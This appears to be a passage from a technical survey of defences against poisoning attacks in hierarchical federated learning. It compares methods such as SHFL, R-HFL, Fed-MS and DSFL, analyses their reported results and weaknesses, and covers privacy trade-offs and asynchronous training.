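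A rough calculation shows that a lone attacker is easier to detect at the edge, while enough attackers making the same shift in one group are easier to detect at the cloud. Suppose honest updates vary around a common mean with standard deviation σ, and a malicious client shifts its own update by δ. At the edge server, the shift is δ/σ standard deviations. Averaging the updates of n clients reduces the shift to δ/n but reduces the honest variation only to about σ/√n. At the cloud server the shift is therefore δ/(σ√n) standard deviations, which for ten clients is about a third of its value at the edge. If k attackers in the same group make the same shift, the cloud figure is k times as large, so four attackers out of ten stand out more at the cloud than each of them does at the edge.

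When regions have similar data, scattered attackers are thus easier to find at the edge, and captured groups are easier to find at the cloud. If the data differ between regions, averaging within each region cannot remove that variation, and the cloud server loses some of its advantage.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection in Cloud-Edge-End Cooperation Networks* that filtering at the edge is also faster than having one server check every client, because the edge servers can all check their clients at the same time.

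An edge server with few clients needs to compare their updates with more than each other, because three attackers are a majority in a group of five. It can use the global model it received from the cloud server or the edge model it produced in the previous round.

### Ranking clients and weighting regions

Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, use the global model as the reference at both layers. The name stands for Secure Hierarchical Federated Learning, and a round has four steps:

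1. Each client i sends its local model Mᵢ to its edge server, which measures the straight-line (L2) distance between that model and the global model G: tᵢ = ‖Mᵢ − G‖.
2. The edge server ranks its clients by this distance and drops the a farthest ones, where a is an estimate of how many attackers it serves.
3. It picks m of the remaining clients at random, asks them to train, and averages their models, weighted by data.
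4. The cloud server measures how far each edge model lies from the global model, computes a weight for each one, and combines them.

In the paper's example, an edge server has ten clients and suspects that up to three are attackers. It drops the three whose models are farthest from the global model, which leaves seven. If 30% of clients take part in each round, it then draws three of the seven at random.

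The draw is random because the clients' data is non-IID. An edge server that always took the three closest models would keep choosing the same clients, and the global model would learn little from the rest. Tavallaie and colleagues attribute the poor results of Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, to this effect.

At the cloud server, each edge server j gets a score that rises with the amount of data Dⱼ behind its model and falls with the model's distance bⱼ from the global model:

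xⱼ = (Dⱼ / smallest D) · (largest b / bⱼ)

The cloud server then chooses the weights wⱼ that maximise

Σ xⱼ · log(wⱼ + 1), subject to wⱼ ≥ ζ and Σ wⱼ ≤ τ

and divides each weight by τ before combining the models. The logarithm makes each extra unit of weight worth less than the one before, so the highest-scoring edge server does not simply take everything. Because the function is concave, the problem has a single best solution, which the cloud server can compute from a formula. Any edge server whose weight would fall below the minimum ζ gets exactly ζ, and the others share the remainder so that wⱼ + 1 is proportional to xⱼ.

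For the stronger of their two attacks, the researchers set ζ = 0.1 and τ = 10 with ten edge servers. The average weight is then 1, and no edge model can have less than 1% of the total weight. Suppose all ten servers have equal amounts of data, and nine of their models lie at distance 1 while the tenth lies at distance 4. The nine score 4 each and the tenth scores 1. Without the minimum, the tenth model's weight would be 20/37 − 1, which is negative, so it gets 0.1. The other nine share the remaining 9.9, or 1.1 each. This reduces the distant model's influence from 10% to 1%.

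Every client starts training from the global model, so the distance between its new model and the global one is the length of its update. SHFL therefore resembles norm clipping in that it checks how far a client has moved the model but not in which direction. It needs no fixed bound on length because it compares the clients' distances with one another. However, it discards the same number of clients whether or not any of them are malicious.

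### How much SHFL gained

Tavallaie and colleagues tested SHFL with 100 clients and ten edge servers for 100 rounds. The stronger attack was projected gradient ascent, in which 5 or 10 malicious clients trained their models to increase the loss on ordinary data and then rescaled the result to match the length of the global model. In the weaker attack, 30 or 40 clients gave their training images random labels. In the non-IID tests, every client held images of a single class.

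The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional, and the Fashion-MNIST network was a simpler, fully connected one. With ten clients using gradient ascent, the best accuracy each method reached at any point was as follows.

| Method | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | Fashion-MNIST, IID | Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
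| FedAvg | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| SHFL | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The researchers report that SHFL reduces the attack's impact on accuracy by up to 31%, but do not define the percentage. It is probably a difference in best accuracy, in percentage points, because it matches the largest gap on IID data (0.56 for SHFL against 0.25 for FedAvg on CIFAR-10). On non-IID data the gaps are much wider, reaching 66 points on MNIST.

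Best accuracy is a lenient measure because a model that collapses keeps its earlier score. With five attackers and IID data, Multi-Krum's accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.6% to 14.1% in round 26, yet its score for that run is 0.97. SHFL's accuracy never fell below 80% in the same test, so the table understates SHFL's advantage on IID data.

Other features of the tests make the advantage harder to interpret. The competing rules ran in a flat network, with all 100 clients connected to one server, so the comparison does not show how they would perform at the edge servers. The researchers also tested SHFL only as a whole, which leaves it unclear how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the weights. Some of the scores are also odd. With 40 clients flipping labels on IID Fashion-MNIST, SHFL scored 0.97, nine points more than FedAvg achieved with no attackers, and the paper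 does not explain why.

Filtering can also do more harm than the attack. When 30 clients flipped labels on IID CIFAR-10, SHFL reached 0.41 and plain averaging reached 0.49. Tavallaie and colleagues attribute this to the attack being weak and the filter removing some useful honest clients along with the malicious ones. Without attackers, filtering did little harm. With a convolutional network on MNIST and a learning rate of 0.1, SHFL was at 83% after 40 rounds and FedAvg was at 90%, but the two were level by round 60.

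### Clusters and angles

*SHIELD* (2025) is a defence developed at the University of Oulu with partners in Dublin and at Aalto. According to Siriwardhana's doctoral thesis at Oulu, *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*, the edge server clusters its clients' updates, filters out outliers and aggregates the clusters before sending anything to the cloud server. The cloud server selects the best cluster and builds the global model from it. An edge server that cannot tell which of its clusters is honest can leave the choice to the cloud server, which can compare models from every region.

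Siriwardhana designed the three-layer method against targeted attacks and later extended it to networks with more layers. The thesis also covers untargeted attacks, data and model poisoning, and both IID and non-IID data. *Robust Aggregation Technique Against Poisoning Attacks in Multi-Stage Federated Learning Applications* (Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version on an augmented-reality task with attackers in different places, which matters because placement can decide whether an attack on a hierarchy succeeds. *SHIELD* reports an effective defence on several datasets and negligible performance loss when there is no attack.

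*Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also filters at two layers, to protect against poisoned local data and poisoned models in transmission. A second filter can catch what the first one missed, but only if the two use different criteria. If both penalise distance from the majority, an attacker who passes the first has a good chance of passing the second, and an honest client with unusual data can be penalised twice.

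Zhou and colleagues' defence, R-HFL, filters only at the edge. Each edge server computes the cosine of the angle between a client's model and the server's previous edge model, and drops the client if the cosine is at or below a threshold t. A cosine of 1 means the two models point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

The researchers tested R-HFL on MNIST with five edge servers of five clients each. Every client held two classes of digits and had a 50% chance of sending a poisoned model in any edge round. Without attacks, the hierarchical network reached 88.7% accuracy. With attacks, accuracy depended on the threshold:

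| Threshold t | Noise added to parameters | Signs of parameters reversed | Noise added to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 40.6% | 1.2% | 84.7% |
| 0 | 41.1% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.65 | not reported | not reported | 82.7% |
| 0.8 | not reported | not reported | 86.6% |
| 0.95 | 86.3% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% |

At the default of 0.5, the filter caught nearly every poisoned model in the first two attacks and none in the third. At 0.65, it caught some in the third, but accuracy was lower than with no filter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that removing a few poisoned models did not make up for losing honest clients. At 1, the filter rejected every client.

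Data poisoning was harder to catch because R-HFL compares whole models, and a client's new model usually points in nearly the same direction as the one it started from. With t = 0.5, any update shorter than about 87% of the edge model's length will pass, whatever its direction. With t = 0.95, the limit is still 31%. The cosine also ignores length, so a client could multiply its whole model by 100 and dominate the average without changing its score. The test would therefore also need to check length.

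### Tracing clients from the cloud

*Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning* (Gouge, 2025), a master's thesis from York University in Toronto, works in the reverse order, from the combined models back to the clients, because intermediate layers hide individual clients from the cloud server. The detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs and typically reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. Gouge trains it on updates from the edge servers and uses it to flag cohorts, the groups of clients behind each edge server, that seem to contain an attacker.

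A flag does not show which member of the cohort is malicious, and Gouge proposes two ways to find out. One scores each client by how often it has appeared in flagged and unflagged cohorts. The other uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a client is malicious, accounting for the autoencoder's error rate. Neither method can tell two clients apart if they are always in the same cohort, because their records are identical. This happens, for example, when the same ten clients always report to the same edge server.

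In an invented example, 10% of clients are malicious and the network forms new cohorts of five at random each round. The detector flags 90% of cohorts that contain an attacker and 10% of those that do not. A malicious client's cohort therefore has a 90% chance of being flagged. An honest client shares its cohort with at least one attacker 34% of the time, so its cohort's chance of being flagged is 0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1, or about 37.5%. Each flag multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by 0.90/0.375 = 2.4, and five flags in a row raise the probability from 10% to about 90%. With cohorts of 20, most honest clients share a cohort with an attacker, so each flag multiplies the odds by only 1.14, and reaching 90% takes about 35 flags in a row.

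Cohort size therefore matters, and Gouge tested several sizes as well as cohorts of unequal size. The thesis considers sign-reversal, added-noise and backdoor attacks, and reports better results than earlier defences for networks without edge servers. However, reshuffling would make some devices lose their fast local connections.

### Wrong estimates and unusual regions

SHFL's edge filter depends on a, the estimated number of attackers among an edge server's clients. Suppose a is three, but five of the server's ten clients are attackers, all with models far from the global one. The server drops three of the attackers and keeps two. When it draws three of the remaining seven clients, the chance of including at least one attacker is 71%. With the same estimate, an edge server with no attackers excludes three honest clients.

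The right number will probably differ between edge servers even when the total is known. If 100 clients, 40 of them attackers, are split at random into groups of ten, the average group has four attackers, but 36% of groups have more and 37% have fewer. Tavallaie and colleagues did not test what happens when the estimate is wrong. One of Gouge's two methods is meant for defenders who know details such as the share of attackers in advance, and the other is for defenders who don't. R-HFL needs no count, but its threshold has to suit an attack the defender has not yet seen.

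The cloud weights can penalise a region whose data is honest but unusual. With ten edge servers, equal data and SHFL's settings, an edge model reaches the minimum weight once it is about 1.9 times as far from the global model as the other nine. An honest region whose model moves twice as far as the rest would therefore lose nine tenths of its influence. This effect could sustain itself, because a global model that learns little from a region continues to fit its data badly, so the region's next updates are likely to be large too.

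SHFL's non-IID tests included clients with data from only one class, a severe test of how it handles differences between individual clients. But Tavallaie and colleagues report accuracy only for the global model, which would not show whether one region's data had been neglected. *SHIELD* could exclude a region more completely, because honest clients outside the selected cluster contribute nothing to that round's global model. Its reported loss of accuracy without attacks is negligible, but an average over all clients can hide a large loss for a few.

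R-HFL penalizes unusual regions less because it compares clients with their own region's model. It can still reject individual clients whose data are unusual for the region. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the filter drops client i with probability pᵢ, training converges as though that client's loss had a weight of 1 − pᵢ. A client that the filter rejects in four rounds out of five therefore counts a fifth as much as one it always accepts. The researchers leave the use of global information to correct this local bias for future work.

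### Groups with a malicious majority

A majority of attackers in a group defeats a median, but it does not automatically defeat a comparison with an earlier model. In R-HFL's tests, when each of five clients had an even chance of being malicious, attackers formed a majority in half of all edge rounds, and accuracy still stayed above 86% at suitable thresholds. However, the attackers changed at random from round to round, so no edge server remained under their control for long. A lasting majority that got small changes past the filter would also shift the edge model that the server uses to check the next updates, and R-HFL resets this reference to the global model only after five edge rounds.

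SHFL's reference is harder for one region to shift because it comes from the whole network. But its edge filter removes only a fixed number of clients, based on an estimated number of attackers. If all ten clients of an edge server are malicious and the estimate is three, the server chooses its participants from the seven remaining attackers, and the cloud weights are the only protection left. Tavallaie and colleagues did not separately examine groups with a malicious majority. If they distributed the 40 label-flipping clients at random, about 15% of groups would have had one, though label flipping is a mild attack.

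Whether *SHIELD* works depends on how the cloud server judges which cluster is best. If the server chose the largest cluster, the defence would fail whenever attackers outnumbered honest clients. Choosing the cluster with the most similar updates could fail even when attackers are in the minority, because colluding attackers can send nearly identical updates.

### Attackers close to the global model

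Attackers who make small changes are the hardest case for any defence based on distance. In SHFL, a client that returns the global model without training it has a distance of almost zero and ranks as the most trustworthy. The edge server ranks the clients before asking the chosen ones to train, so unless it checks again, a client could also send an honest model for the ranking and a poisoned one afterwards.

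The cloud weights also give more influence to closer edge models. With equal data and nine edge models at distance 1, a tenth gets 26% of the total weight at distance 0.5 and 91% at distance 0.1. Its closeness limits the harm it can do in one round. At distance 0.5 it moves the global model by 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.13, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But Fang and colleagues' attacks worked through small pushes that added up over many rounds, and an edge model that barely moves could also stall training by taking most of the weight.

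Tavallaie and colleagues' own records show the weights favouring poisoned models. They list the weights from three rounds in which edge servers 3 and 4 each had an attacker among the clients taking part:

| Edge server | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (attacker) | 1.70 | 1.42 | 0.10 |
| 4 (attacker) | 1.72 | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| the other eight | 0.81–0.85 | 0.81–1.02 | 1.10–1.53 |

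The researchers present round 2 as evidence that SHFL recovers after letting an attacker through. In round 0, however, the two poisoned models had 34% of the total weight, compared with 20% under equal weighting. All clients had equal amounts of data, so SHFL's formula implies that the poisoned models were about a third closer to the global model than the honest ones were. Their weights fell only when they moved away from the global model, so an attacker who stayed close would have kept the advantage.

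The minimum weight leaves SHFL exposed to huge updates. An edge model 1,000 times as far away as the others still gets 1% of the weight, so it moves the global model by ten times the distance to an honest edge model. Setting ζ to zero would prevent this, but an honest region with unusual data could then have no influence.

Most of the attacks in these tests were easy to spot. Tavallaie and colleagues describe poisoned gradients that grew until they exceeded the computer's numerical limits. Rescaling a model to the length of the global model does not bring the two close together, since vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions. R-HFL was tested against random noise and reversed signs. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that modern evasion attacks optimise their updates to pass common defences. Neither Tavallaie and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues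 tested their defences against an attacker who knew the distance or angle that the edge server would accept.

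## When the edge server cannot be trusted

SHFL, *SHIELD* and R-HFL all need edge servers that apply their filters honestly and can read each client's update. But a malicious edge server may tamper with the models that pass through it, and one that follows its instructions may still use individual updates to infer the data behind them. The remedies for these two problems tend to conflict, because detecting tampering requires more comparison of models, which privacy protection restricts.

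### What a malicious edge server can do

A malicious edge server can discard its clients' updates and send the cloud server any model, which then carries the weight of the whole group. It can also skip any filter it was supposed to run. In the earlier network of nine groups of 11 clients, with medians at both layers, an attacker needed 30 malicious clients to control the result, but could do the same with five compromised edge servers and no malicious clients.

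The edge server also controls what its clients receive, so it can send them a false model, which they will then train from and use. If it reports an ordinary-looking model to the cloud, the cloud server has nothing to detect. An attacker who wants a backdoor only in one factory's cameras would not need to get it into the global model. Cloud weights like SHFL's limit the harm a bad report does to the rest of the network, but they do not protect the malicious server's own clients. *Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a server can send a different false model to each client. The clients would not notice, because they do not communicate with one another.

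### The Newcastle tests with malicious servers

Alqattan and colleagues tested tampering with reports in the same networks they used for their client attacks. They compromised 1, 5 or 10 of the 20 regional servers, which average the clients' models, and assumed the servers above them were secure. Each malicious server reversed the sign of its model's parameters.

The damage was small even with ten malicious servers. In the three-level network, the misclassification rate rose by at most 0.4% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 3–4% in both the three-level and the four-level network. The four-level network had the lower error rate on all three datasets.

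The result for ten servers is hard to reconcile with plain averaging. If ten honest servers report roughly w and ten malicious ones report roughly −w, their equally weighted average is close to zero. A neural network whose parameters are all zero gives every image the same scores, so it would misclassify about 90% of a balanced ten-class test set.

The results for one and five servers are less surprising. The averages would be about 0.9w and 0.5w, and in networks of this type, shrinking all the parameters by the same factor mostly leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. (The bias terms, which the network adds at each layer, can upset this.)

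Alqattan and colleagues credit the hierarchy in general terms but do not explain why the honest and reversed models failed to cancel. The uneven division of the data may have contributed, since the servers weighted each model by the amount of data used to train it. If the malicious servers' clients held only 40% of the images, the average would be 0.6w − 0.4w = 0.2w, and much of the model's behaviour could survive. Until the failure to cancel is explained, the experiment is weak evidence that a hierarchy can withstand malicious servers.

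### Clients that compare several servers

In an ordinary hierarchy, a client hears from one edge server and has no way to check what it receives. Fed-MS gives each client several servers to compare. There is no cloud server above them. Each of the P edge servers acts as a complete aggregator, and up to B of them may be Byzantine. A round has three steps:

1. Each client trains its model and uploads it to one server, chosen at random.
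2. Each honest server averages the models it received and sends the result to every client. A Byzantine server sends whatever it likes.
3. Each client now has P models. It takes their trimmed mean, discarding the B largest and B smallest values of each parameter, and starts its next round from the result.

Here the clients apply the trimmed mean to the servers' models, rather than the servers applying it to the clients' updates. Each client uploads to a random server, so every honest server receives a sample from the whole population. If clients always reported to the nearest server, honest servers in regions with different data would produce different models, and the trimmed mean could discard an honest model from an unusual region as if it were malicious.

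The Byzantine servers must be a minority. Qi and colleagues prove that training then converges at the usual rate for strongly convex problems, but the guarantee weakens as the number of Byzantine servers approaches half. The trimming term in their error bound is proportional to P/(P − 2B)², where P is the number of servers and B is the number that are Byzantine. With ten servers, that factor is 0.1 when none are Byzantine, 0.28 when two are and 2.5 when four are.

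The tests used CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and ten servers, two of them malicious. The data differed only mildly between clients. In four separate attacks, the malicious servers added noise to their models, replaced them with random values, partly reversed the latest progress, or sent out a model from two rounds earlier. Fed-MS reached 73–76% accuracy after 60 rounds under each attack, about the same as with no attack. Plain averaging ended at 20% or less under the random-value and partial-reversal attacks.

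In a second test, Qi and colleagues varied the number of servers that added noise. Plain averaging fell to 48% accuracy with one such server and 25% with three, while Fed-MS stayed at about 75%. They did not test four, the most that the theorem allows. Fed-MS was somewhat less accurate on more uneven data, reaching about 70% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 and two malicious servers.

Clients have to know how many servers are Byzantine, or at least not underestimate the number. When Qi and colleagues set the filter to discard one value at each end instead of two, accuracy dropped below 20% under the same two attacks that defeated plain averaging. Each client must also be within range of every server and download P models per round, though it uploads only one.

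Fed-MS assumes that all clients are honest. Its servers use a plain average, so a poisoned upload to an honest server enters that server's model unfiltered. The procedure does not stop a malicious client from ignoring the random choice and uploading to all ten servers, which would shift all ten models in the same direction and leave the clients' filter without a clean model. Qi and colleagues leave the combination of Byzantine clients and servers to future work.

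### Learning in a sub-network with a dishonest majority

A client in a captured group can also recover if it receives sound information from elsewhere. Mclaughlin, Ding and colleagues prove this in *Byzantine-resilient Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning* for a simpler problem than training a neural network. Their agents must identify the true hypothesis from a fixed list. Each agent receives a stream of noisy private observations, which may not be enough to tell all the hypotheses apart, so the agents need one another's evidence.

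The agents form sub-networks and exchange messages with their neighbours. A parameter server at the top can contact any agent directly, but does so rarely because these messages are expensive. Up to F agents in the whole system are Byzantine. For each pair of hypotheses, every agent keeps a running score (a log-likelihood ratio) that rises as the evidence for the first over the second accumulates. The method works as follows:

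1. In a sound sub-network, each agent collects its neighbours' scores and discards the F highest and F lowest. It averages the rest with its own score, then adds the evidence from its latest observation.
2. From time to time, the parameter server asks randomly chosen representatives of the sub-networks for their scores. It queries at least 2F + 1 agents, discards the F highest and F lowest answers, and averages the rest.
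3. The server sends this average to the representatives of the sub-networks that are not sound, and they adopt it as their own score.

A sub-network is sound if it meets two conditions. First, information must still be able to spread through it after removing the Byzantine agents and any F of the remaining incoming links to each honest agent. This requires F to be less than a third of the sub-network's size. Second, the agents from which the information spreads must together have enough data to tell the hypotheses apart. By the theorem, if at least F + 1 sub-networks are sound, every honest agent in the network eventually identifies the true hypothesis with probability 1, even in a sub-network where most agents are Byzantine.

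A small example shows why F + 1 sound sub-networks can be enough. Suppose F is 2 and there are five sub-networks, three of them sound. Both Byzantine agents belong to a fourth, which has three agents. The representatives of the sound sub-networks report scores of 40, 50 and 60 in favour of the truth. The captured sub-network reports −1,000, and the fifth, which is honest but has too little information, reports 0. The server drops the two highest and two lowest values and keeps 40. Whatever the captured and uninformed sub-networks report, the middle value cannot fall below 40, the lowest of the three sound scores. The honest agent in the captured sub-network receives this value whenever the server picks it as the representative, and its Byzantine neighbours cannot intercept the message.

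The result does not transfer directly to federated training. In hypothesis testing, the evidence for the truth grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any bounded error that trimming introduces. Evidence about a neural network's parameters does not accumulate in this way, and honest clients with different data may disagree about them indefinitely. The algorithm also needs to know which sub-networks are sound. It assumes that only agents are Byzantine and that the parameter server follows the protocol, and its network has no edge servers to corrupt. The theorem does suggest giving the cloud server in a hierarchy an occasional direct connection to the clients, so that a malicious edge server cannot control everything they receive.

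### Why hidden updates blind a filter

An honest edge server can still threaten privacy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *PPBR* that edge servers can use clients' models to infer the distribution of their training data, and that even the signs of a gradient can reveal the labels. Clients can prevent this by encrypting or masking their updates, or by adding noise to them, but both methods interfere with filtering.

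Masking changes the clients' values by amounts that cancel out when the values are added. One client might add 7 to its value while another subtracts 7, so each upload looks random but the sum is correct. If five clients hold 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and −20, the server can recover only their sum, −15.7. It cannot find the median, drop the smallest value, or tell which client holds −20, so the poisoned value counts in full.

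Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, so it could in principle support a filter. It handles addition reasonably efficiently, but robust rules need comparison, sorting and similarity measures, which He and colleagues describe as impractical on encrypted models.

Noise leaves the updates readable but makes honest ones look less alike. Under local differential privacy, each client randomises its own message before sending it. For any two possible inputs x and x′ and any message y, the randomisation must satisfy

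P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′)

The privacy budget ε limits how much the message reveals about the input. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. Suppose honest values have a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker shifts its own value by 4, which stands out. If every client adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, the overall standard deviation grows to √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, and the same shift is only 1.3 standard deviations. A malicious client can also choose its noise instead of drawing it at random. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that satisfy the privacy constraints and are designed to evade Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

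### Noise and similarity in RoPPFL

*Towards robust and privacy-preserving federated learning in edge computing* (Zhou, Zheng and Jia, 2024) presents RoPPFL, a framework for hierarchical networks that combines local differential privacy with similarity-based robust aggregation. Clients add noise to their updates before sending them, so they do not have to trust an edge server with the exact values. RoPPFL filters the updates even though the noise makes this harder. The paper analyses the framework's convergence and privacy.

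RoPPFL can lose accuracy in two ways. The noise may cause the filter to misjudge clients, and the noise that remains after averaging enters the model. Zhou, Zheng and Jia report superior performance in their experiments, but the size of the loss in any such scheme depends on the privacy budget and the number of clients. If each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.95 for a group of ten and 0.3 for a group of 100. Aggregation at the cloud server reduces the noise further, but an edge server that has to judge its clients or send them an intermediate model works with the noisier edge average, so small edge groups lose more accuracy for the same privacy.

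### Inspecting groups in DSFL

A server can also check averages of small groups, which reveal less than individual updates but more than a single total. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, do this with two servers side by side, not one above the other. Each client draws random noise ζ and sends w + ζ to one server and w − ζ to the other. Neither message is informative alone, but their average is exactly w, so the noise does not reduce the model's accuracy. A round continues as follows:

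1. The first server places the clients in small overlapping groups, adds up the masked models in each group, and passes the sums to the second server.
2. The second server adds its own half, which cancels the noise. It now has the average model of each group and of all clients together, and it measures the squared distance between each group's average and the overall one.
3. Each client's score is the sum of the distances of its groups.
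4. The first server finds the median score and keeps the k clients whose scores are closest to it, for example eight out of ten.
5. Each server averages its halves of the chosen clients' models, and the two results together give the new global model.

A credit system excludes clients that the filter rejects repeatedly. This helps because one attacker distorts the average of its group, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' buckets, and so worsens the honest members' scores too. Overlapping groups also help separate the honest members from the attacker, as changing cohorts did in Gouge's method. But DSFL adds up the distances instead of averaging them, so a client in more groups will tend to have a higher score even if everybody is honest. In the paper's example, some clients belong to one group while others belong to three.

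In the tests, the attackers flipped labels and reversed the sign of their updates. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows, with the IID result before the non-IID one:

| Method and share of attackers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, 0% | 98.7 / 95.7 | 98.2 / 97.6 | 55.2 / 53.6 |
| FedAvg, 10% | 72.1 / 90.7 | 92.4 / 70.9 | 37.9 / 9.4 |
| DSFL, 10% | 97.9 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 95.8 | 68.9 / 59.4 |
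| DSFL, 20% | 96.1 / 90.1 | 97.2 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 61.2 |
| DSFL, 30% | 94.1 / 91.0 | 97.3 / 92.5 | 68.0 / 61.0 |

DSFL lost little accuracy as the share of attackers grew. It is harder to tell how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, because Herath and colleagues report no run of DSFL without attackers. Compared with FedAvg in a clean network, DSFL with 10% attackers was 4.5 points less accurate on non-IID MNIST but almost 14 points more accurate on IID CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). There is no obvious way for a filter to make an attacked network that much more accurate than a clean one, so the runs probably differed in something besides the defence. The FedAvg baseline is also erratic, with accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-100 rising from 9.4% with 10% attackers to 28.1% with 20%.

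The overhead in time and traffic is clearer. With ten clients, a round took 55.9 milliseconds and used 1,088 kilobytes, compared with 22.4 milliseconds and 512 kilobytes for FedAvg. A scheme based on homomorphic encryption took about a second and used 13.2 megabytes.

Herath and colleagues designed DSFL to fix a flaw in an earlier two-server scheme, LSFL, in which one client colluding with one server could expose everyone's updates. They say DSFL drops LSFL's assumption that the servers do not collude, but their security theorem still requires it, and two colluding servers could recover any update by averaging its halves. Small groups are also vulnerable, because if two members of a group of three share their updates with the second server, it can subtract them from the group's total to get the third. DSFL also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, so it protects clients from a server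 that tries to read their updates but not from one that tampers with the model.

### Tampering behind encryption

Hiding the updates makes a tampering edge server harder to catch, because nobody else can recompute the average it reports. PPBR, a scheme by He and colleagues, addresses Byzantine clients, Byzantine edge servers and privacy together. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients and fewer than half of the edge servers are Byzantine.

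Each client summarises its model in three numbers: the shares of positive, negative and zero values among a random selection of parameters. It adds noise only to these numbers. The edge server sorts the clients into two clusters by their noisy summaries, keeps the larger cluster, and averages its members' masked models through secure aggregation. The cloud server then compares the lengths of the encrypted edge results. It rejects those far from the median length and has any remaining results longer than the median scaled down to that length.

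Since the noise affects only the choice of clients, the model loses less accuracy. In tests on Fashion-MNIST with a privacy budget of 3, the edge servers kept more than 80% of the honest clients. When 40% of clients reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy stayed above 85% for budgets of 7 or more, even with very uneven data. Under two subtler attacks by the same share of clients, accuracy came close to its best only with a budget above 10 and more than 40 clients per edge server, so small edge groups again lose more accuracy.

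Less evidence supports the defence against malicious edge servers, because all the attacks in these tests came from clients. The cloud server checks a model's length but not its direction, so an edge server could report a reversed model of normal length. The edge servers also decrypt the disguised lengths and do the cutting, so the check depends partly on the cooperation of the servers it is meant to catch.

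*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) limits what can be falsified by having each client send only the sign of its gradient for every parameter, so −20 counts for no more than −0.1. Each edge server obtains the majority sign in its group but not individual clients' signs. It masks its weighted result and splits it into shares for the other edge servers, which check that the shares are consistent before the cloud server combines them. The cloud server has no access to any one group's result, provided it does not collude with the edge servers.

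The check can expose an edge server that distributes inconsistent shares, and an error-correcting code can repair shares that a few servers corrupt. But an edge server that invents a majority vote and shares it correctly will pass the check. Joo and colleagues' method can limit the effect of the false vote but cannot detect it, because it looks the same as a true one if it is in the right format.

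## How delay and upload speed help an attacker

When a server does not wait for all its clients, malicious clients can gain from timing alone, without corrupting any server. Honest updates computed on old models differ from one another, so a harmful update stands out less. A client that uploads more often than others also has more influence than its share of the clients.

### Old models spread honest updates apart

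Suppose a model has a single parameter w and every client has the same data. The loss is (w − 3)², so its gradient is 2(w − 3). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, the server produces the versions 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Four honest clients, each training on a different version, send gradients of −6, −3, −1.5 and −0.75. In a synchronous round, all four would have sent −0.75.

The oldest gradient, −6, is 5.25 away from the current one. A server that rejects updates at that distance excludes its slowest clients. If it accepts them and judges by distance alone, it must also accept +4.5, which is just as far away in the other direction. That update pushes the model away from the minimum six times as hard as an up-to-date honest gradient pushes towards it. The server also can't reject every damaging update without rejecting some honest ones. Applying the honest −6 now would move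 w to 4.125, three times as far from the minimum as before.

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that how fast a gradient goes out of date depends on the curvature of the loss. An old gradient is still about right where the loss is nearly linear, but a few model versions can make it useless where the loss curves sharply. A server could estimate the curvature and correct for it, but the computation required grows with the square of the number of parameters.

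Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed this spread in *PoiSAFL*, in image classifiers trained on Fashion-MNIST with 60 clients whose data came from the same distribution. They plotted the updates from a single round without attackers, and these were much more scattered in semi-asynchronous than in synchronous training. Kang and Li (2024) argue in *AsyncFilter* that staleness and non-IID data together make poisoned updates especially hard to tell from honest ones.

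The spread also weakens rules that work as designed. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) defines a robust rule as one whose expected squared error is at most c·ρ², where ρ² is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean and c depends on the attackers' share. If delay doubles ρ, the permitted squared error quadruples.

### Fast clients count more than once

A client that needs T units of time to train and upload sends 1/T updates per unit, so a client that needs one unit sends six times as many updates as one that needs six. *Empirical Analysis of Asynchronous Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Devices* (2025) reports that, with no attacker present, the two fastest of five device types supplied 62% of the updates when the server gave each arriving update a low weight, and 80% when it gave each a higher weight. At the higher weight, the slowest type supplied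 4.5%.

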